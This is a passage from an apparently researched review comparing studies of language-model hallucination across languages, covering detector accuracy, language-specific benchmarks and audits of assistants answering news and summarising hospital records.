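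The studies also differ in model size. The 30-language study tested models with at most 9 billion parameters, while the other two included models with 70 billion or more. Size doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in any of the studies, had the largest gap between English and Icelandic. None of the three studies tested a leading commercial model.

Differences in the questions may matter more. Chataigner and colleagues asked about the same people in every language, whereas Obaid ul Islam and colleagues took the questions for their 30-language study from each language's own Wikipedia. To ensure quality, they used only articles of at least 2,000 characters from Wikipedias with enough collaborative editing. In a small Wikipedia, the articles that pass this filter may mostly be about prominent subjects. If so, the questions in that language covered fewer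 rare facts and were easier, which could offset a real gap between languages. The number of questions also varied, with 367 in Hindi and close to 2,000 in Japanese.

Reference articles also vary in quality. In a study by Chataigner and colleagues, answers in medium-resource languages scored 61.3% when checked against English Wikipedia, but answers to the same prompts scored 47.8% when checked against each language's own Wikipedia. This widened the gap with English from about 10 points to about 22. A thinner article supports fewer true claims, so it makes the model look worse. The judge, Mistral 7B, may also handle other languages less well than English. Using English Wikipedia for every language creates a different bias. When the researchers scored Wikipedia pages in other languages against the English ones, most scored much lower than the English pages scored against themselves, so a model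 that repeated a Hindi article word for word would seem to hallucinate.

The 30-language study has a related problem because its references are only the opening sections of articles. Its annotation scheme covers six types of hallucination, including subjective statements and claims that cannot be confirmed or refuted from the reference. These two types make up 32% of the passages that annotators marked. Some of the tokens counted as hallucinated in models' answers may therefore belong to true statements that appear later in the article or are missing from it.

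MultiWikiQHalluA avoids most of these problems because the passage contains the answer, but this also makes its results harder to explain. A model can copy a rare fact from a passage without having memorised it, so gaps in knowledge can't be the main reason for the high rates in Icelandic. Either the models read and write Icelandic poorly, or the detector judges Icelandic text poorly.

The unit of counting can widen or narrow the gap between languages. Software that splits text into tokens usually breaks words into more pieces in low-resource languages. Thoresen and Smart warn that this may inflate the hallucination rates of those languages, though splitting all words equally would leave the share of hallucinated tokens unchanged. The share rises if the hallucinated words, which are often names, split into more pieces than the rest. Suppose a wrong name takes up two of the 20 tokens in an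 English answer, but six of the 30 tokens in the same answer in another language. The rate per token is then 10% in English and 20% in the other language for the same mistake. Repetition can lower the rate. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found repeated words or sentences in 10% of the 60 German and Arabic answers they read.

The 30-language study and the FActScore study roughly agree on the total number of errors per answer, which matters to someone who has to correct a text. Multiplying the average number of claims in Chataigner and colleagues' biographies by the share that English Wikipedia doesn't support gives about 23 unsupported claims per biography in English, 22 in high-resource languages, 23 in medium-resource languages and 18 in low-resource ones. This calculation ignores the penalty for short answers. The share of unsupported claims is much higher in low-resource languages, but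 the biographies are so much shorter that they contain slightly fewer such claims. *Comparing Hallucination Detection Metrics for Multilingual Generation* (2024) likewise reports long biographies in English and French, and much shorter ones, often with incomplete sentences, in languages such as Thai.

### Whether detectors get worse in low-resource languages

If detectors make more mistakes in languages with less text, they could create or hide a gap in hallucination rates between languages. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested whether detectors do this in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered short questions about capitals, countries and official languages and, in every language but Urdu, multiple-choice questions in science and the humanities.

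One kind of detector was a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations as it answers. Datta and colleagues scored it by AUROC, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100. The table compares the average English and Bengali scores across the four models. The Bengali figures are calculated from the published percentage changes.

| Questions | Model accuracy, English | Model accuracy, Bengali | Detector AUROC, English | Detector AUROC, Bengali |
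|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% | 28% | 79 | 74 |
| Countries | 78% | 28% | 84 | 82 |
| Official languages | 81% | 31% | 83 | 82 |
| Science, multiple choice | 61% | 42% | 80 | 66 |
| Humanities, multiple choice | 66% | 42% | 79 | 62 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors' performance drops much less than the models' does. This is clearly true for the short factual questions, but the multiple-choice results support it less after allowing for guessing. In the humanities, the detector's lead over chance fell from 29 points to 12, a loss of about 60%. The models' lead over the 25% expected from guessing fell by nearly the same proportion, from 41 points to 17. The result for science is similar.

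Some of the apparent fall in accuracy on the factual questions also comes from the scoring. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the reference answer, but names can have several spellings in Bengali or Urdu. In a manual check of answers about official languages, a person agreed with the scoring 78% of the time in Bengali and 100% in English. Most scoring mistakes outside English were correct answers marked wrong. These errors are too small to explain the whole fall from 81% to 31%.

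The choice of training languages made a large difference. On questions about capitals, a detector that uses the model's attention scores and was trained only on English had an AUROC of 80 in English, but only about 62 in German and 52 in Urdu, where chance is 50. After training on all five languages, it scored about 72 in German and 67 in Urdu. A comparison that applied an English-trained detector to Urdu could therefore be meaningless. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues trained on the languages they tested, as did Thoresen and Smart, so both studies avoid the worst of this problem.

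These results apply only loosely to the other studies, partly because Datta and colleagues' detectors don't compare an answer with a reference text. Another reason is that AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers, while a hallucination rate depends on the threshold above which it flags them. Suppose a detector gives every Bengali answer a suspicion score ten points higher than it would give the same answer in English. Its AUROC would be the same in both languages, but with a fixed threshold it would flag more answers in Bengali, even if hallucinations were equally common in both languages.

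### Reading a gap between two languages

A raw gap shows that a detector flagged more text in one language than in another. One way to judge whether the models also hallucinated more is to work out how often the detector would have to be wrong to produce the gap by itself. In Thoresen and Smart's results, detectors flagged tokens in 3% of Cogito-Llama 70B's English answers and 8% of its Danish ones. If the true rate were 3% in both languages, wrongly flagging about one in 20 sound Danish answers would explain the difference. This is quite possible, since the Danish detector mislabelled about 10% of the tokens in its own test. For Icelandic, where 19% of answers contained flagged tokens, the detector would have to wrongly flag about one in six sound answers. That seems less likely, but it can't be ruled out without a published score for Icelandic.

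Comparing models within one language is safer than comparing languages, because the questions, references and detector are the same. The detector flagged tokens in 60% of Qwen3-0.6B's Icelandic answers and 19% of Cogito-Llama 70B's. A detector that is too strict in Icelandic would inflate both figures, but probably wouldn't reverse their order unless it also reacted to differences in how the two models write.

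For a comparison between languages, people would have to label a random sample of the models' real answers in each one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method called PPI++ that combines such a sample with a detector's verdicts on all the answers:

rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (detector's rate on all answers − detector's rate on the sample)

The weight λ is chosen to minimize the estimate's variance. Suppose people find hallucinations in 12% of 200 Icelandic answers, while the detector flags 15% of those answers and 18% of the full set. With λ = 1, the estimate is 12 + (18 − 15), or 15%. Unlike the formula in the 30-language study, this method doesn't assume that the detector's precision on artificial errors holds for real ones. But it needs speakers of every language to check answers, an expense that trained detectors were meant to avoid.

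Even an accurate measurement of the gap between two languages does not show what causes it. A higher rate in Icelandic could come from weaker knowledge, poorer command of the language or harder questions. Researchers could separate the first two causes by asking the same questions in both languages, with and without a passage containing the answer. If the gap disappears when the model has the passage, that suggests missing knowledge rather than trouble with the language, which would leave a gap even with the passage.

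## Question sets and translation tests in particular languages

Researchers can avoid some of the problems of detectors by writing questions with known answers or by having people check a model's output. The hallucination rates they find depend heavily on how they chose the items, and several tests for particular languages over-represent items that models had already got wrong.

### Translations that had already gone wrong

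In October 2025, Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* reported that 17 language models had hallucination rates of 33% to nearly 60% on HalloMTBench, a translation benchmark. Wu, Liu and colleagues built the benchmark to be hard for current models (*Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, 2025). The best models hardly ever hallucinated on older translation tests.

Wu and colleagues collected 370,000 English sentences for each of 11 target languages, or 4.07 million in all. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max translated every sentence, producing about 16 million translations. Three other models judged the translations, and professional linguists reviewed any that at least two judges flagged. The final benchmark has 5,435 confirmed hallucinations, about one for every 3,000 translations. Seventeen models, including the original four, then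 translated the source texts of these hallucinations.

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate, 33.2%. The paper gives the highest rate as nearly 58%, but also reports 84.0% for Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance.

None of these figures measures how often a model hallucinates in everyday translation. The benchmark's source texts are at most 0.13% of the original 4.07 million. If GPT-4o-mini hallucinated on a third of the benchmark's texts and nowhere else, its rate over the whole collection would be about 0.04%. The true rate could be higher, because the judges may have missed some hallucinations. Nobody knows how often models that didn't take part in the first round, such as Seed-X-PPO-7B, would fail on the other four million sentences.

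The ranking is also doubtful. The original four models were tested on their own past failures, while the other 13 were tested only on failures by other models. Two of the judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, came second and third. Wu and colleagues report that the judges agreed with the linguists on 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of error. But they measured this on translations that the same judges had already flagged, so the figures don't show how often the judges reject a sound translation. *HAT* is a newer collection of 350,959 translations in 38 language pairs, annotated by professional translators. It could provide hallucination rates for everyday translation if its creators chose the translations without regard to errors.

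HalloMTBench counts four types of error: leaving the text untranslated, using the wrong language, repeating words over and over, and adding information. For example, one model translated "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" into Chinese and added that the speaker had bought it on Tmall, a shopping site. Wrong-language output made up 69% of GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations and 67% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, while additions made up 69% of Qwen3-Max's.

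Every target language had the same number of sentences, so the counts are roughly comparable. Translations into Portuguese had 1,025 hallucinations, Japanese 784 and Vietnamese 698, but Chinese had only 51. Models often wrote Spanish instead of Portuguese and Chinese instead of Japanese. They confused Chinese with Korean, which has its own script, much less often.

Some of these supposed errors may be correct translations. In one published example, a model had to translate "Small arms (24 September 1999; 26 September 2013)" into Japanese, and the benchmark classifies its output as Chinese. The output is also good Japanese, because both languages write the phrase and the dates with the same characters. The judges had to identify the language from the translation alone, which is hardest for short texts.

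This could partly explain why the hallucination rate in the original collection was highest, at about 0.24%, for source texts under 50 characters. Wu and colleagues instead suggest that short texts give a model too little context. The rate was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer texts.

Results for one language pair may not hold for others. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) re-examined methods for detecting errors in 18 translation directions and found that most conclusions from a single pair did not generalise.

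### Misleading and cultural questions in Arabic

Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, also used models' failures to choose questions. They started with 1,500 questions in Arabic, a few of them translated from TruthfulQA, and removed 347 that were unclear, duplicated or hard to verify. They then put the remaining 1,153 to 17 models and kept only the 327 on which at least three models hallucinated. They wrote 500 more of the kinds that had proved difficult, and people checked the same 17 models' answers to all 827.

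The models' average factual hallucination rate is 58%. On the 826 questions that the researchers dropped for being too easy, the average was at most 2/17, or 12%. If it was 58% on the 327 questions they kept, it was between 16% and 25% on all 1,153. Dropping the easy questions may therefore have more than doubled the average, even before the researchers added the harder ones.

The table gives the rates for seven models. Alansari and Luqman labelled 360 questions as intentionally misleading and about 308 as related to Arab culture. The rates for the remaining questions can be calculated from the published figures.

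| Model | All questions | Misleading | Not misleading | Arab culture | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25% | 31% | 21% | 33% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 33% | 35% | 32% | 45% | 26% |
| Qwen3 235B | 59% | 54% | 64% | 77% | 49% |
| Allam | 69% | 75% | 64% | 69% | 68% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% | 82% | 79% | 86% | 76% |
| Jais | 80% | 91% | 73% | 76% | 83% |
| Noon | 85% | 82% | 87% | 89% | 83% |

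The three models with rates above 80% were Noon, Jais and o3. Noon and Jais are small models built for Arabic. The result for o3 is hard to explain, because o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from the same time, had a rate of 46%.

The misleading questions include 69 with a false presupposition, such as "When did Saudi Arabia gain independence from colonial rule?" Every model hallucinated on some of these. Four of the 17 models did slightly better on the misleading questions than on the rest, although Alansari and Luqman say that models consistently do worse on misleading questions. The instructions asked for brief answers without details. Le Jeune and colleagues found that similar instructions made many models less accurate on misleading questions, so other instructions might have led to lower hallucination rates.

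Cultural questions had a more consistent effect. All 13 multilingual models did worse on them, by 9 to 28 percentage points. For the four models built for Arabic, the difference ranged from 7 points better to 8 points worse. This may mean that training on more Arabic text gives a model more local knowledge, though three of those four models hallucinated so often on all the questions that there was little room for a gap.

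HalluScore has no English version, so it can't show whether models hallucinate more in Arabic than in English. In *Hallucination Analysis in Large Language Models for Arabic Question Answering*, Albahdal, Alawaji and Rassam (2026) asked five older models trick questions in both languages. They report that ChatGPT-4.0 performed consistently across the two languages, and that Gemini and Claude resisted the trick questions best.

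### Counting replies in the wrong language

Counting replies in the wrong language as errors can greatly change the overall score. In BHRAM-IL, Terdalkar and colleagues tested 14 open models on 10,265 questions in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. Their primary score compares each reply with a stored answer in the language of the question. A corrected score compares a reply in another language with the stored answer in that language, if there is one.

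The primary score averages 0.23 out of 1 overall, and the corrected score averages 0.385. If every lost point were a hallucination, the hallucination rate would be 77% before the correction and about 62% after it. This conversion is rough because some tasks give partial credit. The table shows the same calculation for five models with instructions in English.

| Model | Replies in the wrong language | Points lost, primary score | Points lost, corrected score |
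|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29% | 56% | 39% |
| Qwen3 8B | 29% | 58% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 59% | 42% |
| Krutrim 2 | 28% | 71% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 47% | 87% | 74% |

The correction also accepts near matches, so language doesn't account for the whole difference. For questions on India's physical geography, 28% of replies were in the wrong language, and the correction raised the score from 0.10 to 0.38. Language alone could explain this rise only if nearly every wrong-language reply was correct, so looser matching probably explains a good part of it.

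On true/false questions, the two scores are the same, even though over half the replies were in the wrong language. The average score is about 0.52, close to the 0.50 that guessing would give, though Terdalkar and colleagues call this the easiest category because it has the highest scores.

Which instructions seem better also depends on what is counted. When the instructions were in the Indian language of the question instead of English, the average share of replies in the wrong language fell from 30% to 24%. However, models were also less likely to give the right answer, with the average corrected score falling from 0.42 to 0.37.

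The benchmark includes questions that make no sense, such as "Who is the Prime Minister of Gujarat?" (Gujarat is a state and has a chief minister). The corrected score on these questions was 0.57 in English and around 0.38 in the Indian languages. Translation errors could explain part of the gap, because Gemini 2.5 Pro translated most of the benchmark from English and bilingual reviewers checked only a sample of about 10% of the items.

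### Translated and native questions

Most multilingual tests are translated from English. If the translation is sound, all versions cover the same facts, so a difference in facts can't explain a lower score in Odia than in English. But users in Odisha may well ask about different things than users in the United States. In BHRAM-IL, GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 did better than Krutrim 2, an Indian model, on general facts, while Krutrim 2 did slightly better on facts about India.

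In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined whether translated questions rank models in the same order as questions originally written in the target language. They gave 29 models machine translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and tests originally written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. These tests measure accuracy, so they don't distinguish a false answer from an abstention.

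Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.51 to 0.89. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.89 means the two tests put about 94% of pairs of models in the same order, and 0.51 means about 75%. Agreement was highest for exams on subjects that MMLU also covers, and lowest for SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events.

Large models usually outscore small ones on any test, so Thellmann and colleagues also adjusted for model size and reading ability in the language. Translated MMLU still clearly helped predict results in four of the seven comparisons. The evidence was marginal in two, and there was no significant benefit for SwedishFacts. SwedishFacts is the only native test without answer options, so its format may explain part of the difference.

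*MultiLoKo* (2025), an earlier study of 31 languages, found that scores on local questions and on questions translated from English could differ by almost 15 percentage points, averaged across models. The choice of question set affected which languages seemed to need the most improvement, but not the overall ranking of the models. This is compatible with the Nordic and Baltic results, because averaging over 31 languages can hide changes in the ranking for a single language.

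*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does record abstentions. Native speakers wrote 1,064 short questions about local culture in 11 languages, including English, Thai and Korean. Each of 21 models answered every question five times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared their answers with the reference answers. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
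|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 2% | 43% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 18% | 34% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40% | 39% | 22% | 36% |

Claude Opus 4.7 has the fewest wrong answers of the four, but it ranks seventh on the benchmark's main score, which penalises abstentions as well as errors. Chen and colleagues report that the ranking changes sharply between SimpleQA and MSQA. They conclude that fluency in a language is a poor guide to knowledge of its culture. The data fit this conclusion, but differences in subject and difficulty between the two tests could also explain the change in ranking.

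A reviewer checked the questions that GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 or Doubao usually answered correctly and could revise or replace them, so the share of wrong answers is probably higher than it would be for ordinary cultural questions. Native questions also make it hard to compare languages, because the questions may be harder in one language than in another.

### Recognising hallucinations

Two other tests measure how well models recognise hallucinations in text they did not write. The scores help indicate how far to trust a model as a judge in each language, but they are not hallucination rates, because a model that spots an error in another text may still make the same error itself.

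In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models a correct text and a version with one inserted error, and asked them whether the error was a wrong name, a wrong relationship or a whole unsupported statement. They used Google Translate to translate the English texts into Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, and native speakers checked the translations. The table gives accuracy on answers to questions, then on dialogue summaries.

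| Model | English | Arabic | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% / 80% | 85% / 76% | 85% / 75% | 81% / 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% / 77% | 82% / 73% | 82% / 71% | 78% / 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% / 70% | 76% / 66% | 75% / 65% | 72% / 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 66% / 56% | 62% / 51% | 60% / 50% | 57% / 47% |

All 14 models did best in English and worst in Hindi. The mix of errors differs between languages because annotators rejected many edited texts in Hindi and Turkish for bad grammar, especially those with a wrong relationship. This doesn't explain the gap, since GPT-4o scored 6 to 8 points higher in English than in Hindi on answers to questions within each type of error. GPT-4o ranked first overall, but this is less informative because it also inserted the errors.

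The HalluciGen test gives a model a sentence and two paraphrases or translations of it, and the model has to pick the one that the sentence doesn't support. If the sentence is "it is cold and wet", then "it is cold" is acceptable but "it is cold and windy" is a hallucination. In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) tried six wordings of the instructions in English and six in the language of the source sentence. The table gives average F1 scores with English instructions, then with instructions in the source language.

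| Model | Swedish paraphrases | French to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.77 / 0.69 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.57 / 0.49 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 0.58 / 0.38 | 0.53 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.41 |

Models usually did better with English instructions, but Llama 3 70B did better on French sentences with French instructions. Each test has only 100 to 119 examples, so differences of a few points mean little. Mixtral 8x22B scored low partly because it often replied that both versions, or neither, were hallucinations, which counts as invalid.

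The wording of the instructions could matter more than the language. Llama 3 70B scored between 0.20 and 0.87 with different wordings of the German instructions. A much smaller model, trained only to decide whether one sentence follows from another, scored 0.90 on English paraphrases and 0.92 on Swedish ones, so recognising errors of this kind doesn't require a large chatbot.

### Whether the structure of a language matters

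A language's grammar or script could plausibly affect how often models hallucinate. For instance, a model translating "the doctor arrived" into French may have to choose a gender that the English sentence doesn't specify. But no published study appears to have separated the effects of word formation, script, word order or grammatical gender on hallucination rates from the effect of the amount of training text.

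Alansari and Luqman mention Arabic's complex word formation as a challenge for models but don't test its effect. Some of their questions ask for the metre of a line of classical poetry or the grammatical type of an adjective. Wrong answers to these suggest that models know too little about Arabic grammar rather than that the grammar itself causes hallucinations. In Halluverse-M3, every model did better in Turkish than in Hindi, although Turkish builds long words from chains of suffixes. Complex word formation therefore can't be the only factor, but four languages are too few to rule out an effect.

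Gogoulou and colleagues argue that the amount of training text isn't the only factor. With English instructions, EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct beat all three GPT-SW3 models on Swedish paraphrases, although the GPT-SW3 training data contained more Swedish. With Swedish instructions, however, the largest GPT-SW3 model did better, scoring 0.45 to EuroLLM's 0.33. The models also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of training text.

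The best evidence for an effect of script comes from HalloMTBench, where models often wrote Chinese instead of Japanese. All its target languages have plenty of digital text, so a shortage of text is unlikely to be the main cause. But this effect depends on how similar two languages look, and the errors are replies in the wrong language, not false statements. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found no correlation between detector-based hallucination rates and the amount of digital text in 30 languages, but that doesn't imply that the languages' structure explains the differences in rates.

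Researchers have tried to separate the effects of a language's structure from those of training text on outcomes other than hallucination. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) trains many small models to study how word order and vocabulary affect a model's ability to predict text. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) measures how closely models' internal activity matches activity in people's brains. For models trained mostly on English, a language's share of the training text and its structural distance from English had an absolute correlation of 0.89, which makes their effects very hard to separate. After adjustment for the other, each was still associated with the match to brain activity, with absolute partial correlations of 0.47 for training share and 0.34 for structural distance. In multilingual models,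 neither factor had a significant effect.

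## Audits of assistants in everyday use

Most of the studies so far tested models under controlled conditions, often without web search. Audits test products as people use them, with the company's default settings and usually with search on, and the graders are often professionals who know the subject. Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard, but audits tend to ask more ordinary questions, such as who the pope is.

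### News answers in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They asked the same 30 questions, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, but each prompt first asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks during the test. Ordinary users may therefore get answers based on different sources.

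Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context and the handling of opinion, and marked any fault as minor or significant. An inaccuracy is significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Of the answers, 45% had a significant fault and 81% had a fault of some kind. The table gives the share of answers with significant faults. Most of its columns were calculated from the published counts.

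| Assistant | Any fault | Inaccurate facts | Poor or missing sources | Too little context | Inaccurate quotes, if any quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 24% | 10% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 15% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 72% | 13% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 15% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had significant faults in 76% of its answers, by far the highest share of the four assistants, mostly because it named sources without linking to them or linked to pages that didn't support its claims. But it had the fewest answers with significant factual inaccuracies outside quotes. If inaccurate quotes are counted too, all four assistants had significant inaccuracies in between 18% and 22% of their answers.

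The study has no separate category for hallucinations, but invented quotes clearly qualify. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity attributed to the city council a statement that wasn't in the cited article and that the BBC couldn't find elsewhere. Weeks after Pope Francis died, several answers still named him as the current pope, and one of them, from Copilot, also gave the date of his death. These are factuality errors, although Fan and colleagues would exclude any that came from stale training data.

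The EBU's overall figure of 31% for sourcing faults includes both claims that the cited page doesn't support, which are faithfulness errors, and answers with no links at all, which may be entirely true. Missing context can be just as misleading as a hallucination, though it isn't one. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to the source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219, so they found an effect in nearly all the events they examined.

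The closest figure to a hallucination rate is therefore the 20% of answers with significant inaccuracies, including inaccuracies in quotes. According to the EBU's press release (2025), these include both hallucinated details and outdated information. But the 20% leaves out some faithfulness errors that the journalists recorded under other headings. For instance, Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán, when SVT had only reported what his critics said.

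Error rates also depend on which questions are asked. Significant faults other than sourcing appeared in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The organisers preferred questions that many of the broadcasters had covered, so the 30 questions are not a random sample of what people ask. In another test of news answers, by a group called Forum AI, chatbots made factual errors on 26% of prompts about long-running topics and 44% of prompts about breaking news, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. At those rates, someone who asked about breaking news a quarter of the time and long-running topics the rest of the time would get factual errors on about 31% of prompts. If three quarters of the prompts were about breaking news, the rate would be about 40%.

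### Differences between broadcasters

The share of answers with significant faults ranged from 26% to 67% across 23 sets, one for each broadcaster and a second for Finland's Yle, which worked in both Finnish and Swedish. The share with significant accuracy faults ranged from 8% to 40%. Each set has only about 120 answers, but chance can't explain all of this variation. If the true rate of significant faults were 45% everywhere, about 95% of the sets should fall between 36% and 54%.

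Language is only one possible reason for the differences between broadcasters' results. Each broadcaster's prompts named a different source, and some broadcasters have much more material online than others. Each broadcaster's journalists also graded only its own set of answers, so strict grading and bad answers would look the same in the results. The EBU gave all the graders the same instructions and examples and checked the data, but it accepts that differences in grading probably contributed. It also says it didn't design the study to compare countries or languages.

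Several broadcasters share a language, including four that worked in English, three in German and three in French. These broadcasters could measure how much of the difference comes from the graders by swapping some answers and grading them again. Comparing how often answers contain links requires no judgement, because software can check for them. Answers in English were significantly more likely to contain at least one link.

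The wording of the prompt may also have affected what the assistants presented as fact. ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada named Canada and Mexico as the main targets of Trump's trade war, while Perplexity's answer to VRT named the European Union. The EBU suggests that the answer depends on who is asking. That is plausible, but the example doesn't establish it because the answers came from different assistants.

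### Changes from day to day and year to year

Each broadcaster put each question to an assistant only once, so the study can't measure how much answers vary when a question is repeated. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is better suited to this. Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

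Full Fact's staff wrote benchmark answers and graded the chatbots by hand on five criteria. Factuality covers false claims, including hallucinations, and timeliness covers outdated ones. Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded. The other two are transparency about sources and uncertainty, and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on democratic questions. As in the news study, a chatbot could score low without hallucinating.

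Full Fact found that many of the answers were accurate, and that no chatbot repeated the central false claims that circulate about some of the more sensitive subjects. However, some answers presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Answers were clearly inconsistent in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer, so the report's title may suggest more variation than Full Fact found. The Open Data Institute reports high levels of inconsistency in a test of questions about British public services.

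Even moderate variation could make a one-day audit unreliable. Suppose a chatbot has a 20% chance of getting each of 22 questions wrong on any given day. On about nine days in ten, it would get between two and seven wrong, so different one-day audits could easily report rates from 9% to 32%. If it got the same four questions wrong every day, each audit would report 18%. Repeating the questions daily distinguishes these two cases, but it doesn't make the 22 questions more representative.

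Daily testing also doesn't show why an answer changed. The model may have chosen different words at random, the search results may have changed, or the company may have updated the product overnight. Asking each question several times on the same day would help by measuring the random variation alone.

Over longer periods, the product can change a great deal. By the time the news study came out in October 2025, ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Among the BBC's answers, the share with significant faults fell from 51% of 362 in its December 2024 audit to 37% of 237 in the news study. This drop is too large to be due to chance alone, but the fall in significant inaccuracies, from 31% to 25%, could be.

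The two BBC rounds also used different questions, and the EBU says the later set was less likely to include fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants. That could explain part of the improvement. But the earlier round used paid versions of some assistants and the later one used only free versions, which might have made the improvement look smaller.

The broadcasters wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. They don't seem to have published another round, and *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, published by Advanced Television in July 2026, still cites the 2025 figures.

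### Summaries of hospital records

Professionals also use assistants, and the assistants' errors can affect patients. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated a tool that summarises patients' notes in Epic's hospital record software. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises their results. The tool wrote 706 summaries in a group of seven hospitals. The researchers built software to split each summary into "atomic content units", much the same as atomic claims. They used 35 summaries to develop and validate the software, then ran it on the other 671.

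The software flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 units in those summaries as hallucinated. This is a share of claims, not of summaries or patients. The average summary had about 60 units, and about seven of them were flagged. If the flagged units were spread at random, almost every summary would contain at least one.

Yesil Science writes that nearly one in eight clinical facts was fabricated, but doctors didn't check most of the flags. In the validation test, the software agreed with doctors on 286 of 295 units, or about 97%. If it made mistakes at the same rate in the full set, the true rate of fabrication could be anywhere from about 9%, if every mistake was a false alarm, to about 15%, if every mistake was a missed hallucination. The uncertainty is larger than this range suggests, because the 295 units came from only five summaries.

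The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Hospital notes often repeat each other, so this figure doesn't show how much important information the tool missed. Leaving something out also isn't a hallucination. But a summary based on an old note can be faithful to what the tool read and still be wrong about the patient, for instance if it lists a drug the patient has since stopped taking.

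The researchers also compared 385 pairs of summaries in which the tool had generated the second to replace the first. Only 38% of the pairs had the same meaning, although two summaries can differ without either being false, for instance if only one mentions an allergy.

Other medical studies report very different rates, partly because they count different things. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), clinicians marked 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes as hallucinated. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), 42% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits contained a hallucination. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial of software that listens to consultations and writes the notes, 47% of staff who answered a survey reported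 hallucinations. This last figure is a share of staff rather than of notes, so it can be high even if hallucinations are rare. If one note in 100 contained a hallucination, about 63% of staff who had each checked 100 notes would have seen at least one.

Some audits also compare AI with what people would otherwise rely on, which helps in deciding whether to use it. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital and found no significant difference in correctness, though the reviewers trusted the physicians' versions more often. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a trial in New York with less favourable results. Junior doctors edited AI drafts less than physician-written ones, yet senior doctors later found more inaccuracies in the summaries that began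 as AI drafts. An audit of the unedited drafts would not have measured this effect, because the harm depends on which errors the doctor fails to correct.

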